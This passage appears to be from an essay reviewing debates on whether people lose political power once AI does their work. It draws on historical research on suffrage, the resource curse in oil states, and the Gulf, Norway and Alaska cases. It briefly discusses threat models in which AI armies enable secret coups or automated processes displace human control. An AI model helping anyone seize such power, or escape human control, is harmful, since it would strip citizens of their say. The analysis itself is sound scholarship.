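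Christiano argued that if people who lack physical power are bound to lose out, the same should be true of factory owners, whose ownership rests on a legal document and the expectation that the police will uphold it. Somebody with more robots should be able to take the factory. Owners and voters both depend on the law, and AI might strengthen it, because a machine can follow instructions more reliably than an official does. Christiano also doubted that American democracy survives mainly because labour receives about 60 per cent of income.

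The post's author answered that the two sides face very different risks. Workers who revolt must organise millions of people and may die, while the owners of obedient machines can lobby for lower taxes year after year without risking anything. The owners would also gain little from a basic income, since people would only use it to buy back goods the owners had already paid for. Institutions might survive for a while out of inertia, but the author expected them to give way gradually as people in power discovered what they could get away with.

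Another commenter argued that AI would make coups easier to keep secret. A coup today needs many people to join in, and any of them might inform the authorities, whereas an AI army would not report the plot. Christiano conceded that coups could become easier but expected governments to notice and stop anyone building a private robot army. The commenter was more worried that, once a government had automated its army, generals or a head of state might turn it against the public.

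Christiano's point about ownership shows that power would not pass automatically from workers to capitalists, but voters could still lose theirs. Property and votes would both depend on who commands the automated police and army, so the outcome would depend on whether elections still decide who that is.

More recent papers are still divided. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, treats the remedy as political because people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people still have votes and formal authority, but actual power has moved to automated processes that do not respond to them. Both could be right, because people can keep a vote that no longer changes anything.

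### Everyone, or everyone except a few?

Tom Davidson accepts much of the argument about ordinary citizens but doubts that all of humanity would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that people own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages. If AI reliably does what its owners want, presidents and the heads of AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control. He thinks these leaders could probably prevent it, since only a few dozen of them would have to coordinate. He guesses that, in such a world, total disempowerment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want.

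The paper's lead author replied that formal owners don't always control what they own. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how it is spent. A critic objected that kings didn't give up their power peacefully. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British kings yielded power partly because they knew what had happened to others. On that reading, the comparison suggests open conflict more than a gradual loss of power.

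For most people, however, it makes little difference whether power ends up with machines or with a few dozen other people. Davidson's reply weakens the claim about extinction but not the one about bargaining power. Owning some capital would help, but another defender of the paper noted that someone who loses their savings can recover if they can earn wages, but may starve if those savings were all they had to live on.

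Davidson also thinks that a gradual problem leaves people time to respond, with AI to help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further and criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for leaving out social conflict. In its scenario, every feedback loop makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to anticipate what is coming, perhaps long before it arrives, and to change its course. People who act early would still have bargaining power because they could withhold their work. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they think rapid growth could hide the loss of influence and that companies would use their new wealth to weaken the opposition. Neither side has much evidence about whether resistance or the loss of influence would happen faster.

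In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Fernando Borretti argues that people could keep their jobs and still lose their leverage. He raises the objection that if leverage comes from vital physical work, rich countries should have become more authoritarian as they moved into services over recent decades, but the opposite happened. His answer is that a small group of workers can still protect everyone else. Services make up about 80 per cent of the French economy, yet strikes in the remaining 20 per cent can still paralyse the country. Borretti dislikes this answer because it is hard to disprove. If it is right, democracies could look healthy until machines had taken over the last vital jobs.

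## Did ordinary people win political rights because they were needed?

Before 1848, only a few American states and Swiss cantons let nearly all men vote in competitive elections. *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix, 2023) counts 28 countries that did so just after the First World War, or 42 per cent of all sovereign states. The rulers who agreed to this risked higher taxes. In Britain, taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 per cent in 1927, and the rich paid a larger share.

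The argument that people will lose their political power once machines do their work depends on the premise that rulers granted political rights largely because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Economists and historians have several explanations for the spread of the vote, and only some involve that need.

### Fear of revolution

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer men the vote because they feared revolution. The elites could have offered money instead, but people had little reason to expect the payments to continue once the danger had passed.

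Suppose a poor household gets 50 a year under the old regime. It would get 70 in a democracy, where the majority sets the taxes, and 62.5 after a revolution, which destroys part of the wealth it seizes. In a dangerous year, the rulers can hand over enough to bring the household up to 70, but in a quiet year they stop. If one year in five is dangerous, the household averages 54 and would gain by revolting, so payments alone can't prevent a revolution. If four years in five are dangerous, it averages 66 and has no reason to revolt.

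Rulers who are nearly always under threat can therefore stay in power without widening the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why German workers got a welfare state early but no real democracy until 1919. Germany had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century.

Their evidence on Britain is more direct. When Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he told parliament that he opposed universal suffrage and wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the calmer 1850s, Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the House of Commons saw no need. An economic downturn followed, and riots broke out in Hyde Park in July 1866. The Reform Act of 1867 increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

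It is easy to pick historical cases that suit a theory, and a government's fear of revolution can't be measured directly. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, therefore counted revolutions in other countries, reasoning that an uprising in Paris, for example, would alarm the government in Copenhagen and encourage its opponents. Across twelve western European countries from 1820 to 1938, one extra revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a major reform that year. The effect was stronger in countries closer to the uprising.

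The order of events also fits. Revolution broke out in Paris on 22 February 1848, and before the end of March, Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium had all announced reforms. Aidt and Jensen calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least two and a half times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. But they concede that a revolution abroad may also have worked indirectly, by helping reformers within the elite persuade their colleagues.

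The people demanding the vote weren't always poor, either. *Protest and Social Movements in Modern History (ca. 1800–1900)* describes how the French campaign that led up to February 1848 spread through political banquets and united radical republicans with moderate monarchists, both firmly middle-class. What happens after reform also raises doubts about the theory, which holds that poor people accept the vote because they expect it to bring redistribution. Acemoglu and Robinson, who devised the theory, found with Naidu and other colleagues in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy does not lead to a uniform fall in inequality.

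Fear of revolt may explain most of the reforms, but rulers can fear people they don't need, since unemployed people can also storm a palace. Strikes did add to the danger in some places. Sweden's 1909 reform, for example, followed a mass strike as well as demonstrations. But if rulers gave way mainly to the threat of violence, automation's effect on political rights depends less on whether people work in the factories than on whether a revolt could still succeed against automated forces.

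### Mass armies

Need is much more central to explanations based on war. A conscript who doesn't care which side wins can hang back in battle, and officers can't watch everybody. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, argue that rulers with mass armies therefore had to give ordinary men a reason to fight by promising them either money or the vote.

In their model, the choice depends on how much rulers could lose in a war. If they could lose little, they offer nothing. If defeat would be ruinous, a promise of money is enough, because soldiers know rulers won't dare break it before the next war. Rulers grant the vote when the danger falls between these extremes. They keep that promise after the fighting ends because another war may come soon, and cheated men would not fight in it.

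The First World War required enormous armies. Britain mobilised 6.2 million men, or 13 per cent of its population, while Germany and France each drafted roughly a fifth of theirs. Britain removed its remaining restrictions on male voters in 1918, and Germany and Austria adopted universal suffrage at about the same time. Ticchi and Vindigni think women's work in wartime factories helped them get the vote too, but Acemoglu and Robinson attribute British women's suffrage mostly to changed attitudes.

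Prussia shows that rulers could raise an effective mass army without sharing much power. After Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena in 1806, its government abolished serfdom, let people elect local councils and introduced general conscription. It made large social and economic concessions but only marginal political ones.

Ticchi and Vindigni support their model with case histories, not a statistical test, and some of the dates they list fit it poorly. Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Sweden all adopted universal suffrage between 1915 and 1919, though they stayed out of the First World War. They may still have feared an invasion, but they didn't have millions of returning soldiers to reward with the vote. Aidt and Jensen found that being at war was associated with a rise of three to four percentage points in the share of people who could vote, but it didn't reliably predict when major reforms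 would happen.

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014), a study of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, found that railways made it possible to move and supply huge armies, and that precise long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but ordinary people in both countries kept the vote. If military need helped them win it, losing that need was not enough to take it away, at least while governments still needed their work and taxes.

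### Skilled workers and narrower gaps

In Boix's account, early factory owners mainly wanted unskilled workers and paid them badly. Labour's share of British national income fell from around 60 per cent in 1800 to 45 per cent by 1845. The rich expected a poor majority with the vote to tax them heavily, so they kept the vote to themselves and, at most, well-off townspeople.

Twentieth-century factories needed people who could read instructions and install or repair machines, and employers paid more to get them. The average annual wage in the American car industry rose from $594 in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924, although prices rose as well. As incomes evened out and workers became more prosperous, the rich had less to fear from giving them the vote.

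On this account, employers needed workers in both periods. A cotton mill in 1840 couldn't run without its unskilled workers, but hardly any of them could vote. The kind of work employers needed changed between the two periods, and so did what they had to pay for it.

Boix's account does not fit the timing in France and Switzerland, which gave all men the vote in 1848, decades before the assembly line. Aidt and Jensen also found that education and urbanisation did little to predict reform, and that income predicted it only in some of their tests. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of this research for the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI, von Knebel (2026) objects to the related idea that industrialists accepted democracy to get better schools. Von Knebel argues that an educated workforce takes decades to produce and benefits every employer, so a single factory owner had little to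 gain from paying for one.

Acemoglu and Robinson think that rising inequality encouraged reform by causing unrest, whereas Boix thinks that falling inequality made reform acceptable. Both can be right, since inequality may make the poor demand more and the rich more determined to refuse. Aidt and Jensen find some support for Boix, because the threat of revolution did less to extend the vote in more unequal countries.

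### Reform without pressure from below

Some elites may have wanted more voters because they would benefit themselves. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that a small electorate encourages politicians to buy support with personal favours. Suppose a politician can spend £1,000 either on favours or on a sewer worth £2 to each voter. With 100 voters, sharing the money among a bare majority gives each of them almost £20, so the politician can win by promising favours. With 10,000 voters, the same approach gives them only 20p each, so it is better to promise the sewer. Members of the elite who want sewers more than favours should therefore support a wider vote, even if nobody is threatening them.

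Lizzeri and Persico apply this argument to Victorian Britain, whose crowded towns badly needed clean water and drains. The argument helps explain why towns spent more on public health as their electorates grew, but it is less good at explaining why parliament rejected reform in the quiet 1850s, when the towns were already filthy. Aidt and Jensen also did not find that more urban countries were clearly quicker to reform, although urbanisation is only a rough measure of the demand for sewers.

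*Democracy and International Conflict* (2016) proposes that elites let poorer citizens vote in order to wage war more effectively. Poorer voters pay a smaller share of the tax for weapons, so they are willing to buy more of them, and rival countries have to take that into account. In this account, the voters need not threaten anyone or even serve in the army.

Party competition is a simpler motive. In 1866, Britain's Conservatives helped to defeat a Liberal reform bill, and the following year Benjamin Disraeli got a more radical one through parliament, perhaps hoping that grateful new voters would support his party. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that this was his motive. The act increased the number of voters by 145 per cent in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, but by only 45 per cent in the counties, where they were strong, and the Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu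 and Robinson conclude that both parties thought reform was inevitable and competed over its details. Disraeli may still have expected to win, but the figures suggest the act was a poor way to gain votes.

Elites may have extended the vote simply because they came to believe that more people deserved a say. But the writings of Rousseau and Thomas Paine were well known across Europe by the early nineteenth century, and it is hard to see why they would have persuaded Swedish and German elites so much later than British and French ones. Aidt and Jensen tested this explanation by counting how many of 371 influential liberal and radical writers lived in each country, or came from it and lived abroad. A higher count was associated with a wider vote, but the association was too weak to distinguish from chance. The count can't measure how far readers changed their minds, though, and beliefs probably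 mattered a good deal for women, who had mostly gone without the vote even though societies had always needed their work.

### Necessary and unfree

In 1860, cotton made up more than half of American exports, and enslaved people grew most of it. Planters depended on their labour but gave them no rights. Serfs were also indispensable, because they grew the food that kept lords, priests and soldiers alive. People who need someone's labour have a reason to keep that person working, but they don't have to offer good terms if they can use force.

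The bargaining formula allows for this. Indispensable workers got 55 out of 100 when their fallback was 10. If owners can punish refusal so severely that it is as bad for the workers as losing 90, their fallback becomes −90 and they get 5, even though their work is just as necessary as before.

Force can even become more attractive when labour is scarce. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together. If land is free, free peasants will farm for themselves and nobody will pay rent. Landowners who want to live off other people's labour then need the government to stop peasants from leaving. Domar's main example was Russia, where the state tied peasants to the land as its territory expanded in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

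The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of the population between 1347 and 1351, making labour scarce across much of Europe. The surviving peasants should have been able to demand better terms. In England, parliament tried to hold wages down by law, but serfdom had largely disappeared by 1500. East of the Elbe, lords gradually imposed harsher serfdom over the next three centuries. Domar acknowledged that scarce labour could not by itself explain why serfdom declined in England.

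The historian Robert Brenner (1976), in *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe*, attributed the difference to the balance of power between lords and peasants. Villages in western Germany had long experience of managing common land, choosing their own officials and resisting their lords. Many villages further east were newer and had weaker institutions, so lords could impose their will more easily. Critics replied that he underrated the effects of population, and that some eastern villages were better organised than he allowed. But population alone can't account for opposite results from a similar shock.

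Prussia's farms had depended on serfs for generations, but the serfs remained unfree. The government abolished serfdom a year after its defeat at Jena, when it needed a new kind of army. Landowners could force serfs to work, but soldiers fought better when they had something to fight for. Being needed seems to improve people's position most when they can leave, refuse together or quietly do the job badly.

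### From the spread of the vote to automation

If these explanations all hold some truth, automation would weaken some of them much more than others.

| Why rulers widened the vote | Did they need people for it? | What automation would change |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of revolution | Partly, where strikes added to the danger | Strikes matter less; the rest depends on whether revolt could succeed |
| Mass armies | Yes | The reason disappears if machines also do the fighting |
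| Skilled workers and narrower gaps | Partly | Gaps widen unless many people own capital or get benefits |
| Better public services | No | Little, directly |
| Party competition | No | Little, as long as elections are real |
| Changed beliefs | No | Little, directly |

Ben Garfinkel's essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) gives the pessimistic reading. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Some ancient Greek cities came close to democracy, but only for a couple of hundred years. Garfinkel suggests the present may be a "valley" between industrialisation and automation in which conditions happen to suit democracy.

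Part of the argument is that elites' resistance to democracy depends on what they own. Peasants can divide up an estate and keep farming it, so landowners had good reason to fear poor voters. Dividing up a car factory would probably ruin it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrial elites also benefited from public schooling, and workers gathered in cities could threaten them more easily than scattered peasants could. After full automation, most people would live on benefits or investments. Redistribution would disrupt production less, so voters might demand more of it, and elites would no longer benefit from an educated public or be harmed by strikes.

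Garfinkel estimated about a four in five chance that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, assuming that people and states still exist. One reader objected that this estimate needed a better count of how often trends continue after lasting two centuries, and suggested staying closer to even odds until somebody had made one. The objection is fair, because the long history of dictatorship is weak evidence about a world with mass literacy and long-established parliaments. The forecast therefore depends heavily on theories of democratisation that Garfinkel calls very hard to confirm.

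### What keeps a democracy going

How people got the vote doesn't explain why they still have it. The factories of the 1920s may have helped create democracies that would now survive without them. People can also lose the vote while their work is still necessary. Boix counts only 13 countries with universal male suffrage and competitive elections in 1940, fewer than half as many as after the First World War. Germany still needed workers to run its mines and railways in 1933, although mass unemployment had made individual workers easier to replace.

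Von Knebel's review treats the rise of democracy and its survival as separate questions. It attributes the rise to growth, greater equality, governments' need for soldiers and the value of educated workers, and the survival to better economic performance, success in war and better use of information. On economic performance, research quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* finds that in countries that became democracies between 1960 and 2010, GDP per head was about 20 per cent higher over the next three decades than it would otherwise have been.

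Von Knebel expects automation to erode most of these advantages. A dictatorship whose machines do the research no longer needs free-thinking engineers, and one with automated weapons no longer needs loyal soldiers. AI might also help a central government process the amount of information that Soviet planners couldn't handle. A democracy's advantages also don't protect it directly. A president may be better off as a dictator even if the country would be poorer, so something else must prevent a takeover.

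In the review, von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for democracy's rise, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of what frightened governments in 1848, and Aidt and Jensen's evidence on revolutions abroad is much more relevant. The choice of cases also affects the conclusion, because the review concentrates on reforms that rulers began or helped along and largely leaves out revolutions.

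Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is more optimistic about rich countries. Democracies broke down 69 times between 1800 and 2007. Half of these breakdowns happened in countries with an income per head below $2,500, a third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none in a country above $10,000. Boix suggests that an extra tax matters less to rich people as they get richer, so they have less reason to overthrow a government that raises it. Elections also let voters replace politicians who ignore a new problem, provided the owners of AI don't use their money to capture those politicians. Even if full automation sent all income to the owners of capital, Boix thinks a complete collapse of democracy in advanced countries would be unlikely. Democracy looks much less secure in poorer countries, which may lose their factories to robots elsewhere.

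Whether capital can move abroad may matter as much to democracy as how rich a country is. Boix expects digital know-how to be usable almost anywhere, which should reassure its owners that they can leave if voters tax them too heavily. Von Knebel worries that computing power and data could be more like oil, tied to one place and worth seizing the state to protect. Both possibilities are worrying for people without work. Owners who can easily move their capital may tolerate elections because voters can't take much from them. If capital can't leave, voters have more to tax, but its owners have more reason to end democracy.

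Boix's record of breakdowns also can't show whether rich democracies survived because they were wealthy or because they needed workers, since all the rich democracies in it needed their people to work. More years of the same data would not solve this problem. Countries that grew rich by selling oil come closer to separating the two explanations.

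## What happens in states that live on oil instead of their people's work?

In 1970, the economist Hossein Mahdavy pointed out that Iran's government could grow without taxing Iranians, because foreigners paid it for oil. He called Iran a rentier state, one that lives on payments for a resource as a landlord lives on rent. He also observed that a government with this kind of income can afford to bribe some of its critics and coerce the others. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces five decades of research back to his essay. Hazem Beblawi later added that in such a state only a few people help produce this income, while the rest distribute or spend it. Later scholars reversed the slogan "no taxation without representation" to "no representation without taxation".

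Oil states are the closest thing we have to economies that don't need their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) sets out two opposite predictions that researchers make about how rulers of such states will behave. Rentier-state theorists expect rulers to prevent unrest by funding schools, clinics and subsidies, since they have plenty of money and want to stay in power. Other political scientists and economists, who build formal models of elite behaviour, expect rulers to neglect the population. Healthy, educated workers add little to a ruler's income when that income comes from oil, and they may be better at organising against the government.

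Both predictions are about welfare. Political rights are a separate matter, and researchers have studied them much more.

### Does oil prevent democracy?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether oil makes states less democratic, using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He used each country's oil exports to predict its score on a 0-to-10 democracy scale five years later, controlling for income, previous score, the size of the Muslim population and OECD membership. He estimated that oil dependence as high as Kuwait's or Nigeria's lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points.

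Oil damaged democracy much more in poor countries. If a country of twenty million people with an income per head of $800 finds a field that produces $10 billion of oil a year, the model predicts that its democracy score will fall by almost a full point within five years. With an income per head of $8,000, the predicted fall is only 0.16 points. Ross saw no harm to democracy from large discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States.

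Exports of other minerals had a similar effect to oil, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many more people and brings the state less money. Ross also found that governments relying more on taxes on income, profits and ordinary purchases tended to be more democratic. Accounting for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent, and accounting for military spending in a separate test reduced it by 6 per cent, so most of the effect remained unexplained.

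The weakness of this method is that Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences such as geography. Ross reported in a footnote that oil had no statistically significant effect in such a test.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 to test whether each of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals became less democratic as its resource income rose. Only eight did. In 19 countries democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

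In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and objected that most of those two centuries could not show oil's effects. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per head before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also took most of the profits. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, the host governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent in 1974.

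Andersen and Ross found that between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. From 1981 to 2002, the yearly chance of a transition to democracy was 3.70 per cent in countries without much oil and 1.56 per cent in oil producers. If those rates held for twenty years, about 53 per cent of dictatorships without much oil would become democracies, but only 27 per cent of those with it. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, as Haber and Menaldo had observed, but countries without much oil changed much more, and a study that follows only oil states can't detect that difference.

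Andersen and Ross calculated that oil explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after the mid-1980s. They admit that they can't prove the seizures of the 1970s caused the change.

If oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, that matters a good deal for the argument about automation. Oil needed few workers in 1960 as well, but in the 1970s the money started going to governments rather than foreign companies. So oil states may have resisted democracy because their rulers had an income of their own, and not simply because production could do without most people. It is hard to be sure, because oil prices also jumped in the 1970s, and the worldwide wave of democratisation that oil states missed did not begin until the following decade.

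The effect of oil also seems to depend on a country's politics before the discovery. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared each of 12 countries with a weighted mix of countries that had resembled it beforehand but had no oil shock. In most cases, the country with oil ended up less democratic than the mix, but this did not happen in countries that were already highly democratic. The sample is small, but the result agrees with other research, cited by Andersen and Ross, which finds that oil helps dictatorships survive and has no effect, on average, on democracies.

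Smith and Waldner are more sceptical. They think the curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there the evidence suffers from survivorship bias, because the small oil principalities that lasted long enough to enter the data are an unusual group. Latin American oil producers became democratic, Mexico and Indonesia are among the large producers that gave up long dictatorships, and oil may even have paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Ross's first study gives this view some support, since accounting for the peculiarities of the Arabian Peninsula cut the estimated effect of oil by about 60 per cent, though it didn't remove it. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross still considers the evidence robust that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

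These researchers disagree about how widely the curse applies. Their evidence is mostly about people who never had much say in government and found it harder to gain any, and very little of it shows oil destroying an established democracy.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per head from natural resources. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and in each country one man held power for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same period. Child mortality normally counts deaths before the age of five and infant mortality only those in the first year, so using child mortality for both countries would not make the gap any smaller.

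Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's ruler in the 1960s, Sultan Said, behaved much as the pessimistic models predict. He refused to share the new oil money and thought education was dangerous, telling British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". His 1968 budget allocated 75 per cent of spending to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education.

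A rebellion began in Dhofar, the southern region of Oman, in 1965. Its leaders complained that Omanis stayed poor while oil made their neighbours rich, and from 1968 they aimed to take over the whole country. In the summer of 1970, a second group attacked the army in the north. The sultan's son, Qaboos, deposed him that July with British support. Oman had 750 schoolchildren in June and 10,000 by December. The number of schools grew from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973.

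Sultan Qaboos of Oman could pay for both schools and soldiers. Government spending more than doubled by 1971 but was still only 92 per cent of revenue. Defence and security made up 45 per cent of a much larger budget in 1975. By 1976, the army had defeated the rebels in Dhofar.

British diplomats' confidential reports make this one of the better-documented cases of a ruler spending on welfare out of fear. But Britain had unusual influence in Oman, and Qaboos may also have wanted to look better than his father. Eibl and Hertog therefore tested the idea worldwide by comparing countries where a mass movement seriously threatened the government with similar countries that faced no such threat. In oil-rich countries where a movement wanted to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment over the next 15 years was on average 15 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have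 been. In countries without much oil, such movements had no clear effect on secondary enrolment. Separatist movements in oil-rich countries also had no clear effect, perhaps because better schools are unlikely to win over people who want their own state.

Only nine oil-rich countries with this kind of threat had the necessary data on secondary schools, so one or two unusual cases could change the result. Movements also don't arise at random, and the result comes from left-wing ones, which are the most likely to demand welfare. Still, the theory explains what a simple comparison of oil income can't. Omanis produced no more of the country's wealth in December 1970 than in June, but refusing them had become more dangerous for the ruler. In the bargaining formula, the rebels gained by making his fallback worse.

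Drago and Laine's worry about a later return to repression is partly justified, since Eibl and Hertog find that rulers used more force and provided more welfare after such threats. But Oman's government kept paying for public services after the country's left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s. Eibl and Hertog think welfare tends to last because cutting it would give people a reason to unite against the ruler. So the terms of a social contract can outlast the threat that produced them, at least while people might threaten the government again.

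Most studies find that oil is bad for health and education, but Eibl and Hertog point out that many of them compare oil states with other countries of the same income. Oil raises national income quickly, but schools and hospitals take years to build, so a newly rich oil state looks bad beside a country that became rich slowly. A few studies that avoid this problem find that oil improves health and education. Finding oil can lead to neglect on the scale of Equatorial Guinea's, but it normally doesn't.

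### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies allow a more direct test of whether being needed brings good treatment, because the people who do most of the necessary work there don't receive most of the benefits. In Qatar, foreigners make up well over 90% of the workforce. They build the roads, staff the hospitals and keep the gas plants running. Citizens get free schooling and health care, cheap or free electricity and water, and a good chance of a comfortable government job.

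Migrants in the Gulf states have far fewer rights than citizens. Under the *kafala* (sponsorship) system, a foreign worker's permission to stay has traditionally depended on one employer. Several Gulf states have loosened these rules in recent years, but migrants still can't vote, have little or no right to form unions, and almost never become citizens. The treatment of Qatar's construction workers shows that doing work a country can't manage without isn't enough to give people bargaining power.

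Qatar would come to a halt if all its migrant workers left, but employers can easily replace any one of them from countries where wages are much lower. Striking together is very risky because the government can deport strikers. Migrants also compare the job with what they could earn at home, so they may accept terms that no citizen would consider. They are much freer to leave than the serfs and enslaved people of earlier centuries were, but like them, they have little bargaining power even though the country depends on their work.

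The citizens' benefits are harder to explain by economic need, but fear of revolt is part of the explanation. Eibl and Hertog report that after the Second World War, radical movements across the region frightened the other Arabian monarchies into expanding welfare quickly, including those with no colonial officials and no palace coup. Citizens also matter to their rulers in ways that national income doesn't measure. They fill the ministries and many of the senior posts in the army, and a ruling family relies on their loyalty, or at least their willingness to leave it in charge. They are also cheap to satisfy when there are few of them, as in Qatar, where only a few hundred thousand citizens share one of the world's largest gas reserves.

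The benefits that Gulf states provide offer some encouragement to people who fear that nobody will look after them once machines do the work, but Gulf citizens have little control over those benefits. In May 2024, Kuwait's emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Later that year, Qatar held a referendum that ended elections to its advisory council. Both governments kept paying for schools and hospitals. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5 per cent value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, after oil revenue collapsed, without needing an elected parliament's approval.

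Rulers have to consider how people will react to cuts in subsidies and other state spending. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) asked Qataris to choose between subsidies and kinds of state spending, and found a clear order of preference. A government that knows this order can begin with the cuts people mind least. That gives citizens some influence, but much less than a vote on the budget would.

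The migrants' position also shows how a fully automated economy might exclude people. Gulf states share their wealth generously, but only with those they choose to count as members of society. A country that no longer needed foreign workers would have one less reason to admit foreigners, and people born in countries without AI companies or oil might have no government rich enough to support them.

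### Norway and Alaska

Norway, already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, saved much of the income in a fund that was worth about $1.7 trillion in early 2025, or more than $300,000 for each resident. Governments aim to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year, which is roughly what they expect it to earn after inflation. Parliament could abandon this rule by an ordinary vote but has so far kept it.

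Norway, often cited as proof that a democracy can live on a resource and still serve everyone, still depends on its people's work. Most Norwegian adults have jobs, and the government gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil. Fuel exports were worth about 13 per cent of Norway's national output in 1995, according to Ross's figures, against 46 per cent in Kuwait. Norway does show that voters can keep control of a huge public income, but a Norwegian government that ignored its workers would soon be in trouble even with its oil fund.

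Alaska goes further than Norway by paying part of its oil wealth directly to residents. Voters wrote the Alaska Permanent Fund into the state constitution in 1976, and nearly all residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982. An ordinary state law set a formula for the amount.

When oil prices collapsed after 2014, Alaska faced a deficit of more than $3 billion. The state had no income tax or general sales tax. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former senators sued, arguing that the law required the full payment.

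In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs, holding that the state constitution protected the Alaska Permanent Fund's savings but not the yearly dividend paid to residents. The constitution generally forbids the legislature to reserve revenue for a particular purpose in advance, and the court found that the 1976 amendment creating the fund made no exception for dividends. Legislators therefore had to approve the money each year, as they did for schools or roads, and the governor could veto it. The dividend formula was still law, but residents couldn't enforce it in court.

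Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy governor in 2018 after he promised to restore full dividends, but the legislature refused to pay them. It has since set the amount each year according to what it thinks the state can afford. Each resident received $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high and the payment included a supplement for energy costs, and $1,000 in 2025.

The cut also hit poorer families harder. Losing $1,000 per person takes a tenth of the income of a family of four earning $40,000, but only a hundredth if the family earns $400,000. In 2017 the state's House of Representatives passed an income tax that would have taken more from high earners, but the Senate rejected it. Alaska, a democracy, changed its social contract through a veto, a court case and several elections, and poorer residents bore much of the cost. They were still free to fight the change, and the dividend remains one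 of the main issues in Alaskan politics.

When the veto halved their dividend, Alaskans kept their livelihoods because most of them could still work. If the dividend had been their whole income, the veto would have been a disaster for them, but they would also have had much stronger reasons to vote out anyone who cut it. We can't tell from Alaska which of these would have mattered more.

### Would AI income work like oil income?

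Oil rulers depend on other people in several ways more than the owners of an automated economy would. Oil runs out, or loses its value when customers switch to other fuels, so a sensible ruler has some reason to prepare the population for other work. Saudi Arabia's plans for life after oil include new industries and more jobs for women. Drago and Laine point out that AI doesn't run out in the same way.

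Oil is also worth little to a country that can't sell it. Oil states need customers with money, most of whom earn it by working, and their governments suffer when prices fall or other countries impose sanctions. An automated economy could use much more of its own output. The family in Carvalho's example, whose robots grow its food and do its housework, doesn't need to sell anything.

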